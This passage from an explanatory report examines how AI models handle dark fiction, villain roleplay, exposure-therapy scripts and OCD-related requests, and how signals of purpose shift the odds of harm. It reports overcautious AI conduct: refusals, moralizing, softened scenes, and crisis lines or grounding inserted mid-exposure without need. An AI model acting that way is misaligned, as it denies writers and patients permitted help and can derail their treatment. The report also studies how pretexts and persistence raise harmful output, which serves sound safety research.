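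Only the hospital map involved dark material, and the researchers describe just a handful of refusals across dozens of prompts. So a novelist today is probably more likely to get a scene with something missing than a refusal.

### Stories that avoid trouble

Models tend to write pleasant stories even when the prompt contains nothing dark. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, using the same short prompt each time. In most of the 11,800 stories, someone lives in or returns to a small town where people are losing touch with their traditions, organises a community event and puts things right. The stories sanitised real conflicts and contained almost no romance.

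Other researchers have found a similar tilt. In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025), characters in AI-written science fiction got on better with one another than those in human-written stories. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that AI stories cluster around positive, calm feelings. The tilt also appears outside fiction. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), models answering as ordinary people used words such as "violence" and "attacks" less often than real respondents.

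These studies show what models write by default, not how they respond when asked to write a killing. But models fall back on their defaults wherever a writer leaves something open. If a novelist describes the murder in detail but says nothing about the next morning, the model may write one in which the neighbours come together to help.

Models also tend to end the suspense early. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by stopping a story after each sentence and having a model guess the ending 100 times. The score is the share of guesses that are wrong. Over the last fifth of the text, stories from *The New Yorker* averaged 0.607 and two collections of amateur stories averaged 0.311 and 0.375. Stories by ten leading models averaged 0.215, meaning that nearly four in five guesses were right.

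This measure assesses unpredictability, which is not the same as fear. If readers know from the first page that the victim will die, a killing scene would score badly but could still be terrifying. A model may also guess endings more accurately when another model wrote them. As a check, five expert readers rated six of the AI stories for tension, and their ranking broadly matched the scores.

When Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 first plan in detail what to reveal and what to hold back, its score for the last fifth rose from 0.137 to 0.340. A writer who knows to ask for such a plan can recover some of the suspense, so one effect of softening is extra work for the writer.

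Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, looked for softening in conversation. They held 24 writing sessions with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, half on dark subjects (a serial killer, a narcissist and a virus) and half on harmless ones, such as making breakfast. They found that the model toned down the style or emotion of the writing ("tone policing") in 20.8 percent of the sessions and added a lesson nobody asked for ("moralizing") in 25 percent. Moralizing was rarer on dark subjects (8 percent) than on harmless ones (42 percent).

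The findings offer horror writers limited reassurance, because the researchers never asked for anything frightening. They tested for tone policing by asking the model to rewrite dialogue as slang, and for moralizing by asking for a hero who realises that lying was the only way to save the day. The percentages also come from very few sessions. Moralizing appeared in one of the 12 dark sessions and five of the 12 harmless ones, and the three raters often disagreed about what counted. The researchers suggest that the model may have written less on dark subjects, leaving less room to moralize, but a novelist might find a brief, cautious scene about a serial killer just as disappointing as a moralizing one.

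### Villains who shout

Playing a villain tests more directly whether a model can portray immorality. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters from existing stories, from saints to villains, and had an AI judge mark each lapse from the character's personality. A performance started with 5 points, lost points for each lapse and gained a small bonus for length. The average score was 3.21 for the most virtuous characters, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for selfish characters and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between good people with flaws and selfish characters, and scores fell only slightly further for villains.

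In one scene, two scheming rulers meet outside a tower that one of them wants to enter. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that scored highest on villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 had the rulers insult, threaten and shove each other. Claude's version is arguably more violent, but both characters have lost the cunning that made them dangerous. A filter for violence would be more likely to flag this softened version than GLM-4.6's faithful one.

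Yi and colleagues blame safety training, since models that have learned to be honest and helpful might struggle to play liars. Some of their own results fit this poorly. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest villain scores, below every Claude model, although the researchers single out the Claude family for its strong safety training. The models also lost at least as many points on loyal characters as on manipulative ones. Villains may be harder to play simply because a schemer has to say one thing while wanting another. All the models in this test are at least a year old.

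### Before and after training

Researchers need to compare the same model before and after training to find out whether training causes the softening. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for fiction with OLMo, whose developers have published versions from several stages of its training. The raw version is trained only to continue text. Later versions are also trained to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and solve problems with checkable solutions. The researchers cut off human-written stories partway through and had each version write the rest.

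The researchers measured how far the subject moved from one sentence to the next, and how uneven those moves were. A human writer may stay with a locked door for a paragraph and then jump to a childhood memory, which makes the moves very uneven. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the raw model's continuations were 8 percent less uneven than the originals. The gap grew to 15 percent after the first stage of further training and kept growing after that. A separate program labelled the emotion in each sentence. With training, conflict and surprise became rarer and neutral sentences became more common.

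This is the best evidence that training flattens stories, but it doesn't show that safety training is responsible. The later versions learned many things the raw one didn't, including how to be clear and orderly. The researchers also had to prompt the raw model differently, which may explain part of the first gap. If the people who grade replies prefer tidy prose, a model could still write flat horror after a company removed every rule about violence.

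### Filters and counselling

Therapists depend on filters as well as models, so Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois applied the Pennsylvania method to counselling. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* tested three filters on 258 transcripts. OpenAI's filter flagged 2 percent and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1 percent. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28 percent, but about 90 percent of its flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers much of what a counsellor does.

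These low rates are good news for people who want to discuss distress with a chatbot, but they don't mean the filters understood the conversations. The researchers had marked harmful material by hand, including replies in which a counsellor was aggressive or dismissive. OpenAI's filter caught 9 percent of it, ShieldGemma 3 percent and Llama Guard 34 percent. A smaller model the team trained for the purpose caught 51 percent. The transcripts came from a collection made to study good and bad counselling, so they don't show how a filter would treat a script in which a mother imagines stabbing her child.

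### Three ways to break up an exposure

Even when the filter lets a conversation through, the model can spoil the exercise. Suhas and colleagues tested this with prolonged exposure, a treatment for PTSD in which the patient retells a traumatic memory as vividly as possible. During the retelling, as in Shear's grief treatment, the therapist mostly just encourages the patient and asks for distress ratings, and saves discussion for afterwards.

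The researchers took 250 moments from simulated sessions and had four models reply to the patient. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The Google and OpenAI models are small and meant for cheap or mobile use. Three larger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, judged each reply by comparing it with one from a model trained on the treatment.

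Nearly all the replies acknowledged the patient's pain. Many then did something that a therapist using this treatment would avoid.

The most common mistake was calming the patient too early. In one scene, a patient reliving a car crash is frozen in front of oncoming traffic and rates their distress at 8. The model trained on the treatment just asked for another rating. Qwen told the patient they were safe in the room and guided them through a slow breath. Grounding the patient at this moment pulls them out of the part of the memory they came to face.

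Gemini sometimes mistook a memory for a present emergency. In one case, a patient describing a past hostage-taking got to the point where sirens could be heard. Gemini told the patient to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene and get somewhere secure if possible, while the reference reply was a question about how the gunman reacts. Patients in this treatment often use the present tense to make the memory vivid, so a model that relies only on the latest message can easily make this mistake.

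Models also recommended crisis lines and emergency services when nobody was in danger. When a patient recounted a sexual assault, Qwen treated the account as "active harm" and urged them to contact the emergency services or a crisis hotline immediately. A patient who has finally managed to describe the assault might conclude that the story was too much for the listener.

The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. Appropriateness means the reply suits the treatment overall, and fidelity means it fits the current phase.

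| Model | Appropriateness, routine (12 scenes) | Appropriateness, near crisis (175 scenes) | Fidelity, near crisis (175 scenes) | Appropriateness, highest risk (6 scenes) | Fidelity, highest risk (6 scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
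| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The models differ widely. The judges objected to crisis lines 139 times for Gemini, 83 times for Qwen, 50 times for GPT-OSS and only twice for Sonnet. GPT-OSS also gave 20 empty or nearly empty replies, 16 of them in scenes near crisis. Sonnet's result suggests that a model can stay with a painful memory, although even Sonnet often said more than the treatment allows. After the sexual assault scene, for example, it told the patient that the shame belonged to what had happened and not to them, which is kind and true but which a therapist would normally save for the discussion afterwards.

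### How far to trust the therapy study

No patient took part, and no clinician scored the replies. The scenes come from a collection of transcripts that Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues made with an earlier Claude model (*Thousand Voices of Trauma*, 2025). Seven therapists read two of the transcripts. They found the simulated patients detailed and engaged, but three called the sessions "not appropriate" and four only "somewhat appropriate". One suggestion was that the simulated therapist stop repeating phrases such as "take a deep breath".

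The scores for the highest-risk scenes should carry almost no weight. Each average rests on 18 verdicts, from three judges on six scenes. The paper also gives two different sets of scores for these scenes, with no explanation. Sonnet's appropriateness is 0.72 in one and 0.33 in the other. The paper's "crisis cliff", a collapse in the models' scores at the highest risk, depends on these numbers. The decline from routine to near-crisis scenes is better supported, because the near-crisis group has 175 scenes.

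The "highest risk" label is also doubtful. GPT-5.4 sorted the scenes by risk, and this level was meant for acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm. But the six scenes at this level include the hostage memory, and in the published passage the patient is describing a past event and expresses no wish to die. GPT-5.4 may have made the same mistake as Gemini. If some of the other scenes did show a patient about to attempt suicide, abandoning the exercise might be the right response, but it would score badly for fidelity.

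The judges often disagreed about what was appropriate, with an agreement score of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Opus 4.6 gave the replies an average of 0.52, while GPT-5.4 gave the same replies 0.90. Suhas and colleagues think Opus was right because it recognised exposure therapy, while GPT-5.4 rewarded warmth. That is plausible, but a clinician would need to confirm it. The judges agreed no more than chance would predict about whether a reply gave false reassurance, so the study can't support any claim about how often that happened.

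The counts of mistakes also overstate the number of bad replies. The researchers analysed 866 cases in which a judge scored a reply as inappropriate, but the averages in the table imply that these are individual verdicts, so one bad reply can count three times. Sonnet used the phrase "you are safe" in 34.4 percent of its replies, nearly as often as Qwen (36.8 percent). The researchers call the phrase a violation of the treatment, yet all three judges ranked Sonnet first. Either the phrase does less damage than the researchers believe, or the judges overlooked it.

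A second experiment weakens the idea that some models are simply better at this. The same four models did exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, challenging an unhelpful thought and offering a more balanced one. All four did well on 146 ordinary exercises. The researchers then added a line such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 exercises on everyday matters like housework and sleep. The judges flagged safety messages in 31 percent of these cases for Sonnet and in none for Qwen or Gemini. GPT-OSS left more exercises unfinished, and its completeness score fell from 0.92 to 0.71.

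GPT-OSS did worst in both experiments, but Sonnet went from the model least likely to insert crisis lines to the only one that added safety messages. The ranking was therefore only partly the same in both, although Suhas and colleagues say it was the same. They count Sonnet's messages as interference, but most therapists would follow up if a client mentioned thoughts of self-harm before asking about the housework. Sonnet usually completed the exercise and then checked on the client, which seems better than helping with the housework and ignoring the thoughts of self-harm. The instructions were to leave out crisis resources unless the danger was imminent, but asking a client about such thoughts is different from reciting a hotline number.

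The paper's title, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, also makes a causal claim that the experiments did not test. The researchers compared four finished models from four companies, which differ in size, data and much else. They did not test any model before and after safety training, as was done with OLMo before and after its later training for fiction. The models might instead have picked up the habit from the many texts in which a kind listener tells an upset person to breathe. Human therapists interrupt exposure too, so the habit can arise without AI safety training.

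The individual examples are stronger evidence than the averages. It is clear without a panel of judges that a patient remembering a hostage-taking should not get instructions for surviving one. The study shows that widely available models made such mistakes in 2026 and that one of them made far fewer. It can't show how often these mistakes would happen with real patients or whether newer models still make them.

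### What a mild answer costs

The mildest harm from a refusal is delay. Koenitz and colleagues got past some refusals by trying again or adding a sentence, which takes a few minutes, but it takes longer for someone who doesn't know what caused the refusal. Some of the writers who worked with Qin and colleagues even found a refusal useful, though their requests were harmless and the refusals came with suggestions. The defenders of caution are nearly right that a refusal does no harm to a novelist who has other tools and time to spare.

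Softening does more harm when it changes what the work means, for example when a model makes two schemers start shouting or calls a genocide a "population displacement". The same softening does more harm in a classroom than in a novelist's draft, because the novelist can repair it with some work, while a student usually doesn't notice it.

In treatment, softening could lead people to stop facing what frightens them. One interruption probably does little harm if a therapist is there to restart the exercise. It could do more harm to a person practising alone at home, who may take it as a reason to stop for good. This is a reasonable prediction from the theory of exposure, but nobody has observed it happening with a chatbot.

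*Position* (2025), a paper arguing against overcautious health advice, raises the same concern about people who aren't in treatment. For example, a man with health anxiety might ask about an ordinary headache and get a list of rare diseases and advice to see a doctor urgently. The list protects the company but gives him something new to fear. The paper accepts that people with OCD or anxiety shouldn't use chatbots for reassurance, but says many will anyway, some without knowing they have a disorder. It argues that overcautious answers harm these people but doesn't measure the harm.

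### What nobody has measured

None of these studies asked a model for a frightening scene and then checked whether it frightened anyone. Researchers have measured surprise, conflict and villainy in the text, but a horror reader might enjoy a story that scores poorly on all three. A cheap experiment would have horror fans read a model's original scene and a version that a horror writer had made darker, then rate their fear and enjoyment of each without knowing which was which. Their ratings would show whether softening makes a scene less frightening or less enjoyable for them.

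It is also unknown how often AI models respond to real requests by refusing, softening or interrupting. Forum posts overrepresent complaints, and test prompts cover only what researchers thought to ask. Companies could estimate the rates from their own records, but none of the tests described here used such records. Refusals would be fairly easy to count, but softening is harder because someone has to judge what the person wanted and what the model left out.

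For therapy, the most useful missing comparison is with human therapists. Many of them also calm patients too early, so a model that interrupts a third of the time might be worse than a specialist but no worse than the clinician a patient would actually see. Researchers could give the same scenes to practising therapists and have specialists score all the replies without knowing who wrote them.

Even that would not show what interruptions do to patients. A trial could randomly give people already in exposure therapy one of two chatbots for their practice at home, one that calms them when their distress rises and one that lets them continue unless they seem to be in danger. The researchers would then compare symptoms, drop-out and any serious harm several months later. Until there are results like these, nobody can say how many people a frightening answer harms or how much the others lose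 when the model holds back, so both sides of the inequality used in the case for caution are unknown.

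## Which signals separate purpose from harm

Artists and clinicians say that a model can usually infer the purpose of frightening material from the conversation. People who argue for caution reply that anyone can give a good reason, as Adam Raine allegedly did when he said he was building a character. A sign of honest purpose is useful only if people with that purpose show it more often than people without it, and some signs are much easier to fake than others.

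### How far a signal should shift the odds

The numbers in this example are invented. A million people ask a model for a scene in which one character poisons another, and one in 1,000 of them wants to poison a real person. Some requests include an extra detail, such as a claim to be a novelist. The table shows how such details change the share of requests that are harmful.

| What the request includes | Harmful requests | Honest requests | Share that are harmful |
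|---|---|---|---|
| Any request for the scene | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A claim to be a novelist | 300 (30%) | 299,700 (30%) | 1 in 1,000 |
| A long manuscript | 20 (2%) | 199,800 (20%) | about 1 in 10,000 |
| A request for operational detail, such as the dose | 500 (50%) | 9,990 (1%) | about 1 in 21 |
| A long manuscript and a request for operational detail | 10 (1%) | 1,998 (0.2%) | about 1 in 200 |

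Claiming to be a novelist does not change the odds of harm, because poisoners make the claim as often as honest people do. The manuscript is ten times more common among honest people, so it cuts the risk to about a tenth. Requests for operational detail are 50 times more common among poisoners, which raises the odds of harm from 1-to-999 to 50-to-999, or about 1-to-20. About 20 out of 21 people who ask for the dose are still honest, because honest people far outnumber poisoners.

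A manuscript is probably weaker evidence when someone also asks for the dose, which the last row doesn't account for. A poisoner who wants the dose has a reason to supply a manuscript. If poisoners pasted in manuscripts as often as novelists do, a manuscript would be no better evidence than the claim alone.

Whether a model should give a detail depends mainly on how much harm the detail could do. A model that treated everyone who asked for the dose as a poisoner would be wrong 20 times out of 21, but it might still be right to leave the dose out. By the inequality in the case for caution, refusing does less damage than answering when the harm is more than (1 − p)/p times the benefit. If every harmful request led to a harm that refusing would have prevented, the threshold would be 20 times the benefit for a risk of 1 in 21, and about 10,000 times for a risk of 1 in 10,000. A death by poisoning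 is far more than 20 times worse than a murder scene with no dose in it. If the detail were how to open a cheap diary lock, the same 1 in 21 risk would be a good reason to answer.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide its Claude models recommends a similar approach. It advises the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and look for the best reply to that whole group, so the model doesn't have to decide whether this particular novelist is lying. Context changes who is in the group. People who ask for a poisoning scene on page 200 of a shared draft are a different group from those who ask for one in their first message, and nearly everyone who writes that they have pills on the table needs help.

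The weakness of the exercise is that the model has to guess who is in the group. A lurid request may bring murderers to mind much more easily than crime writers, even when thousands of crime writers sent it. No company has published real figures to replace the invented ones above.

### Roles, products and earlier work

A stated role or purpose is the easiest signal to fake, because it takes only one sentence, but it can still help a model decide what to write. A script for exposure therapy needs to be in the present tense with no comforting ending, whereas a novelist may want the same scene from the killer's point of view. The model can use the stated purpose in this way without treating it as proof that the request is safe.

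Models respond to the role a user appears to have. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) presented models with the same mental health cases written in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95 percent of replies to caregivers and patients but 66 percent of replies to clinicians. The difference is sensible, although 66 percent is oddly high for users who present themselves as professionals. The only sign of a user's role was also the way the message was written, which anyone can imitate.

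Stating a professional role can make a model more likely to refuse. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small models harmless prompts that look harmful, on subjects such as violence and crime. Some prompts began with a line in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or to work for a national supreme court. These lines made refusals between 2 and 20 times more common in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3, rarely refused with or without them. Two of the models refused more often after a polite claim to be a lawyer than after a prompt designed to override their safety rules.

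The researchers also tested real court documents. Llama 3.1 refused to extract information from 18.8 percent of English paragraphs about criminal cases, and from 69 percent when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. On the harmless prompts about violence, the same claim raised refusals by the Swiss model Apertus from 2 to 32 percent in French, but only from 1 to 2 percent in German. Nobody knows why this happens, but Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that the prompts were already close to what the models had learned to refuse, and that adding the claim was enough to trigger a refusal. All four models were small enough to run on an office computer, so the largest commercial models may behave differently. But a therapist who uses a small private model to protect patients' records could also get more refusals after mentioning their job.

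The product is harder to fake, because a user of a clinic's app normally can't rewrite the operator's instructions, and an AI company can close the account of an operator who misuses its model. The signal is strong when the operator checks its users, for example by giving accounts only to the clinic's staff, but weak when the operator and the user are the same person, such as someone who runs a model on their own computer and writes all its instructions. The product also suggests who is likely to be asking, such as children in a homework app.

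Earlier work in a conversation is some evidence of a user's purpose because it takes time to produce. If a novelist has spent three weeks on a book with a model, the model can check whether a killing in a new scene fits the plot and the characters. A single long manuscript is becoming weaker evidence, since AI can now write one in minutes, but weeks of revisions, abandoned chapters and arguments about a minor character are harder to imitate.

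A person's history can also make a request more worrying, and the Raine family argues that Adam's months of messages about suicide should have done so. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's revised Model Spec advises models to use a person's history to adjust the reply, but not to overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of the current request. If a woman who discussed her depression with a model last year is now writing a crime novel, the model shouldn't give her a crisis line number with every chapter. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about hard cases.

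### What the request itself contains

A model can consider whether a detail improves the scene or would only help someone carry out the act. In a poisoning scene, the victim's numb fingers and the killer's small talk frighten the reader, while the dose and the name of a supplier mainly help a poisoner. That is true even if the user is lying about writing a novel. Honest writers also ask for such details for the sake of accuracy, but few readers will check the dose.

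Leaving out the detail also seems to annoy people less than refusing outright. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but nothing a person could act on more than halved negative reactions compared with flat refusals. The person's motive for asking barely affected these reactions. The researchers conclude that developers should work on better refusals and worry less about detecting intent. That makes sense for a poisoning scene, where the dose is easy to remove, but it doesn't help the artist who wanted a tornado without butterflies, because that request had no dangerous detail to leave out.

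A real, identifiable target is another warning sign. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a woman is followed home, and gives the full name of a former colleague, her street and the time she leaves work. A story hardly ever needs a private person's real address. The absence of a real name is much weaker evidence that a request is harmless, since a user can change a name in seconds. A real name isn't enough to show harm, because a daughter may write a bitter memoir about the father who beat her, and a teacher has to name the officer who ordered a massacre. The main test is whether the text would help someone find, frighten or hurt a living person.

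A model can also consider who the text is meant for. A page of threats might be part of a thriller or a message to an ex-wife. It looks more like a message if the user wants it short enough to send by phone, or full of details that only she would recognise. The user can easily leave out the recipient, though, just as they can leave out a real name.

Material for someone else is often legitimate, but it matters whether that person knows what it is. A therapist's script is for a patient who has agreed to hear it and knows it is an exercise. A widower might ask for a letter in his wife's voice to keep in a drawer. If he plans to tell his daughter that her mother wrote it, the words could be the same, but his daughter would not know that a model wrote them.

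### Age, danger and a plan

Some statements are believable because they put the person making them at a disadvantage. A user who claims to be 13 will probably get less from the model, so few adults have a reason to pretend to be that young, but a 13-year-old may get more by claiming to be 30. Indirect signs are easier to misread, since a user who mentions homework due on Friday may be a pupil, a parent or the teacher who set it.

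A model should usually believe a user who says they have taken pills. Most people who say this have no reason to lie, and if one of them is lying, an unnecessary offer of help wastes a few minutes. The model should be much slower to conclude that someone is safe, since many people hide suicidal plans. It also has to distinguish a character's words from the user's. "I have the pills here" means something different inside a scene than in a message sent after the user has stopped writing it.

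How a person describes danger can affect whether a model recognises it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares similar crises described in different ways. In one example, an invented school principal is thinking about suicide. When he described ordinary despair, the small model OLMo-3-7B offered sympathy and suggested that he talk to someone he trusted. When he described his plan in the terms of a religious delusion, the same model endorsed it. The example suggests the model had learned to recognise how sad people usually talk, and missed the danger when he sounded inspired.

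A plan with steps, limits and an end suggests that someone has thought about how much distress is useful. The therapist's hierarchy has ten steps, and in Shear's grief treatment the imagined conversation with the dead person ends after 10 to 15 minutes. Anyone can copy such a plan from a website, so having one is fairly weak evidence. It is more convincing if the person follows it, for example by stopping after step 3 and coming back a week later with distress ratings. A plan is also reassuring only about harm to the person who made it, because people who intend to hurt others make plans with steps too.

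### What happens when people explain themselves

When a model refuses a request, an honest user will often explain why they want the material. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such explanations. They gave innocent purposes to 398 requests that look harmful and ran 5,970 simulated conversations with 14 models. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course. For each request, the researchers listed the harmless pieces of information the user needed, about 18 in all, and counted how many the model provided.

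When the models saw only the request, they provided between 10.5 and 37.6 percent of this information, depending on the model. When the request included its purpose, they provided between 25.1 and 72.1 percent. Thirteen of the 14 models did better still when the user explained over several turns. So the models were often able to help but had misinterpreted the request.

After an unhelpful answer, replies to users who explained their purpose scored 16.4 points above a model's average for helpfulness, while replies to users who complained scored 7.1 points below it and were no safer. A novelist who argues with a refusal will therefore probably get less help than one who describes the book. This is hard on people who don't know to explain, since complaining is a natural response to unfair suspicion.

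However, all the simulated users had innocent purposes, so the test cannot show whether a model can tell an honest explanation from a pretext. A model that believed everyone would have done very well on helpfulness. An AI judge also rated every reply for harm from 1 to 5, and a conversation counted as harmful if any reply scored 4 or more. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of harmful conversations rose from 7.9 percent at the first reply to 12.2 percent after users explained their purposes. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 9.4 to 65 percent. Both models became more helpful, but Qwen also provided a great deal that the users' innocent purposes didn't require.

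Part of this increase comes from the length of the conversations, because more replies mean more chances for one to go wrong. Qwen's average worst score rose from 1.5 to 3.9 when users explained their purpose, and to 3.3 when they only complained, rephrased the request or hesitated. Persistence therefore accounted for most of Qwen's increase, and the explanation added about 0.6.

Conversations that began with a firm refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with a partial or full answer. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that developers can't judge a model's safety from its first reply. A model that refuses a novelist's first message but then accepts any excuse inconveniences novelists while doing little to stop anyone else.

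### Risks that appear only in context

Context can also show that an ordinary reply is dangerous for a particular person. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries in the Global South. The researchers scored each ChatGPT reply on its own, then again with health information the user had shared in earlier conversations. With that history, the share of high-risk replies was 1.35 to 1.64 times higher. The biggest increases were among requests that had looked harmless. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) tried a similar comparison for health and financial advice, using user profiles.

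These studies covered practical advice, so the figures don't apply directly to horror or exposure therapy. But the same thing could happen with a gentle poem about going to sleep forever, if the user described a suicide attempt last week.

*DailySafe* (2026), a test of how well models notice hazards during everyday conversations with pictures, judges each reply on the evidence available at that point. A model loses nothing for failing to predict a hazard that appears later, which is fair because nobody could have known about it yet. But one unsafe reply fails the whole conversation, even if the model corrects itself afterwards. The test scores helpfulness separately, so a model can't get full marks just by being cautious. The same approach would suit a long horror role-play. A model could write 40 frightening messages without a mistake, then fail at the 41st by continuing the story after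 the user says that, in real life, they want to die.

### Unwanted thoughts and real intent

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is a hard test for all these signals. A mother who asks for an exposure script about stabbing her child names a real person, a weapon and a violent act, and a mother who meant to do it would write much the same thing. *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* notes that violent offenders and people with OCD can have thoughts with similar content. The thoughts are associated with violent behaviour in offenders but reportedly not in people with OCD, some of whom go to great lengths to prevent the harm they imagine.

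The thought is also very common. According to *Maternal unwanted and intrusive thoughts of infant-related harm, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression*, between 70 and 100 percent of new mothers have unwanted thoughts of their baby coming to harm, and as many as half have thoughts of harming the baby on purpose. Suppose every mother who went on to hurt her baby had first thought of harming the baby on purpose. If half of all other mothers had the same thought, it would only double the odds of danger. If a third had it, which is close to the lowest estimate, it would triple the odds. The request for operational detail in the invented example multiplied the odds by 50.

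Clinicians therefore look at how the person relates to the thought. For *Consensus recommendations for the assessment and treatment of perinatal obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD)*, Mulcahy, Long and colleagues (2023) asked 15 professionals and 14 women who had had OCD around the time of a birth to rate possible recommendations over three rounds. The two groups agreed that clinicians should find out whether the thoughts go against or fit with what the parent wants. Parents with OCD tend to push the thoughts away and avoid what triggers them. If a parent looks for triggers or dwells on the thoughts in increasing detail, the clinician should consider other explanations.

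Exposure therapy reverses two of these signs. The mother picks up the knife on purpose and listens to a detailed story of the thing she fears most. A model that learned the signs from a clinical guideline could mistake a patient doing her therapy homework for a dangerous parent. But the thought still horrifies her, and a therapist has assessed her and planned the exercise. A model can look for these things in the conversation, but it can't check whether they are true.

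The mother may also struggle to describe her own wishes, because doubt about them is part of her disorder. At one stage of the study by Mulcahy and colleagues, all the professionals but only 64 percent of the women rated the question of whether thoughts are unwanted as important. The researchers report that women who did not endorse items of this kind mostly answered that they didn't know or that it depended. If a model asks the mother whether she wants to hurt her child, she may reply that she isn't sure. A clinician who knows OCD would expect that answer, but a filter might treat it as evidence that she does.

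Mental health professionals make this mistake too. In one study described in *Beyond risk management* (Piotrowska-Chen, 2026), they misidentified 38.9 percent of written OCD cases, including 31.5 percent of those with aggressive obsessions. In another study, a video about OCD symptoms cut psychology students' error rate from 18.5 to 5.4 percent, so people can improve fairly quickly. Piotrowska-Chen warns that cautious psychiatric wards can end up punishing openness, because the patients who confess most are the most likely to face restrictions. A chatbot that responds to the mother's first confession with alarm could likewise teach her to keep quiet.

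Mistaking real danger for OCD can be fatal. Piotrowska-Chen lists intent, planning, access and behaviour as signs of real risk, and warns that staff who are too sure a patient has "only OCD" may act too late. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline* advises clinicians to fully assess a mother's thoughts of harming her baby before referring her to child protection. It says such thoughts are usually dangerous only if she is suicidal or has postpartum psychosis, a severe illness in which a new mother loses touch with reality. A mother who calmly explains that her baby is possessed and has to die is in a very different state from one who has hidden all the knives because her thoughts frighten her. A filter trained to react to distress might rate the calm message as the lower risk.

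Unwanted thoughts of harm and suicidal thoughts can also occur in the same person, and Zaboski and colleagues say that clinicians should assess them separately. A woman who is terrified that she might jump off a bridge may have an obsession, but people with severe OCD do sometimes attempt suicide. The panels in Mulcahy and colleagues' study supported offering crisis resources, such as helplines, to people who disclose OCD symptoms around the time of a birth. That is a reason for a model to mention these resources at some point, though it needn't list them during every exposure exercise.

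### When a question becomes a compulsion

A new mother who has never heard of intrusive thoughts might ask a chatbot, "Can someone suddenly snap and hurt their child?" The answer relieves her, and she stops asking. A mother with OCD might type the same question, then rephrase it ten times before midnight. The model can't tell the two apart from the first message.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which tested chatbots with simulated vulnerable users, includes an example of a safe reply to someone with intrusive thoughts. The chatbot explains that such thoughts are common and treatable, gently questions the person's belief that the thoughts mean something terrible, and suggests professional help. That would be a good answer for both mothers the first time they ask, but by the eleventh time it has become the reassurance that keeps the disorder going.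 In the audit, ratings also depended on both the user's aim and the chatbot, so a person who gets a careful answer from one product may not get one from another.

Repetition is the clearest sign, and a model can count it. Zaboski and colleagues suggest measuring how many times a person returns to the same worry. But a parent may also ask again because they were too tired to understand the answer, or because the baby has a new symptom. Repetition is more telling if the first answer was clear, nothing has changed and the person wants the answer worded with more certainty.

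A model can't rely on people to say they have OCD, because up to 75 percent of cases in the United States are undetected or undiagnosed, according to a report Barkhuff cites. She suggests that chatbots could stop answering a question that someone asks repeatedly, or pause a conversation that has lasted for hours. People could get around either measure by opening a new chat, unless the model remembers earlier ones. Some people in her sample also got reassurance they hadn't asked for from the AI answers above web search results. One poster had turned to AI during a spiral of obsessive worry because they feared they would hurt themselves without reassurance. A model might stay silent if it missed the danger in such a case, and would probably reassure the person again if it missed the compulsion.

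## When to answer, ask, adapt or stop

A model can only estimate who is asking, however carefully it weighs the signals in a conversation, and it still has to choose a reply. A person who was fine in the first message may also be distressed by the fortieth. AI companies have written rules for both problems. Therapists and people who run haunted houses have dealt with them for longer, and they can see the person they are dealing with.

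### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec of 29 October 2026 leaves a lot of room for dark material. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the most serious prohibitions unchanged, so the detailed examples in the October 2025 version are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

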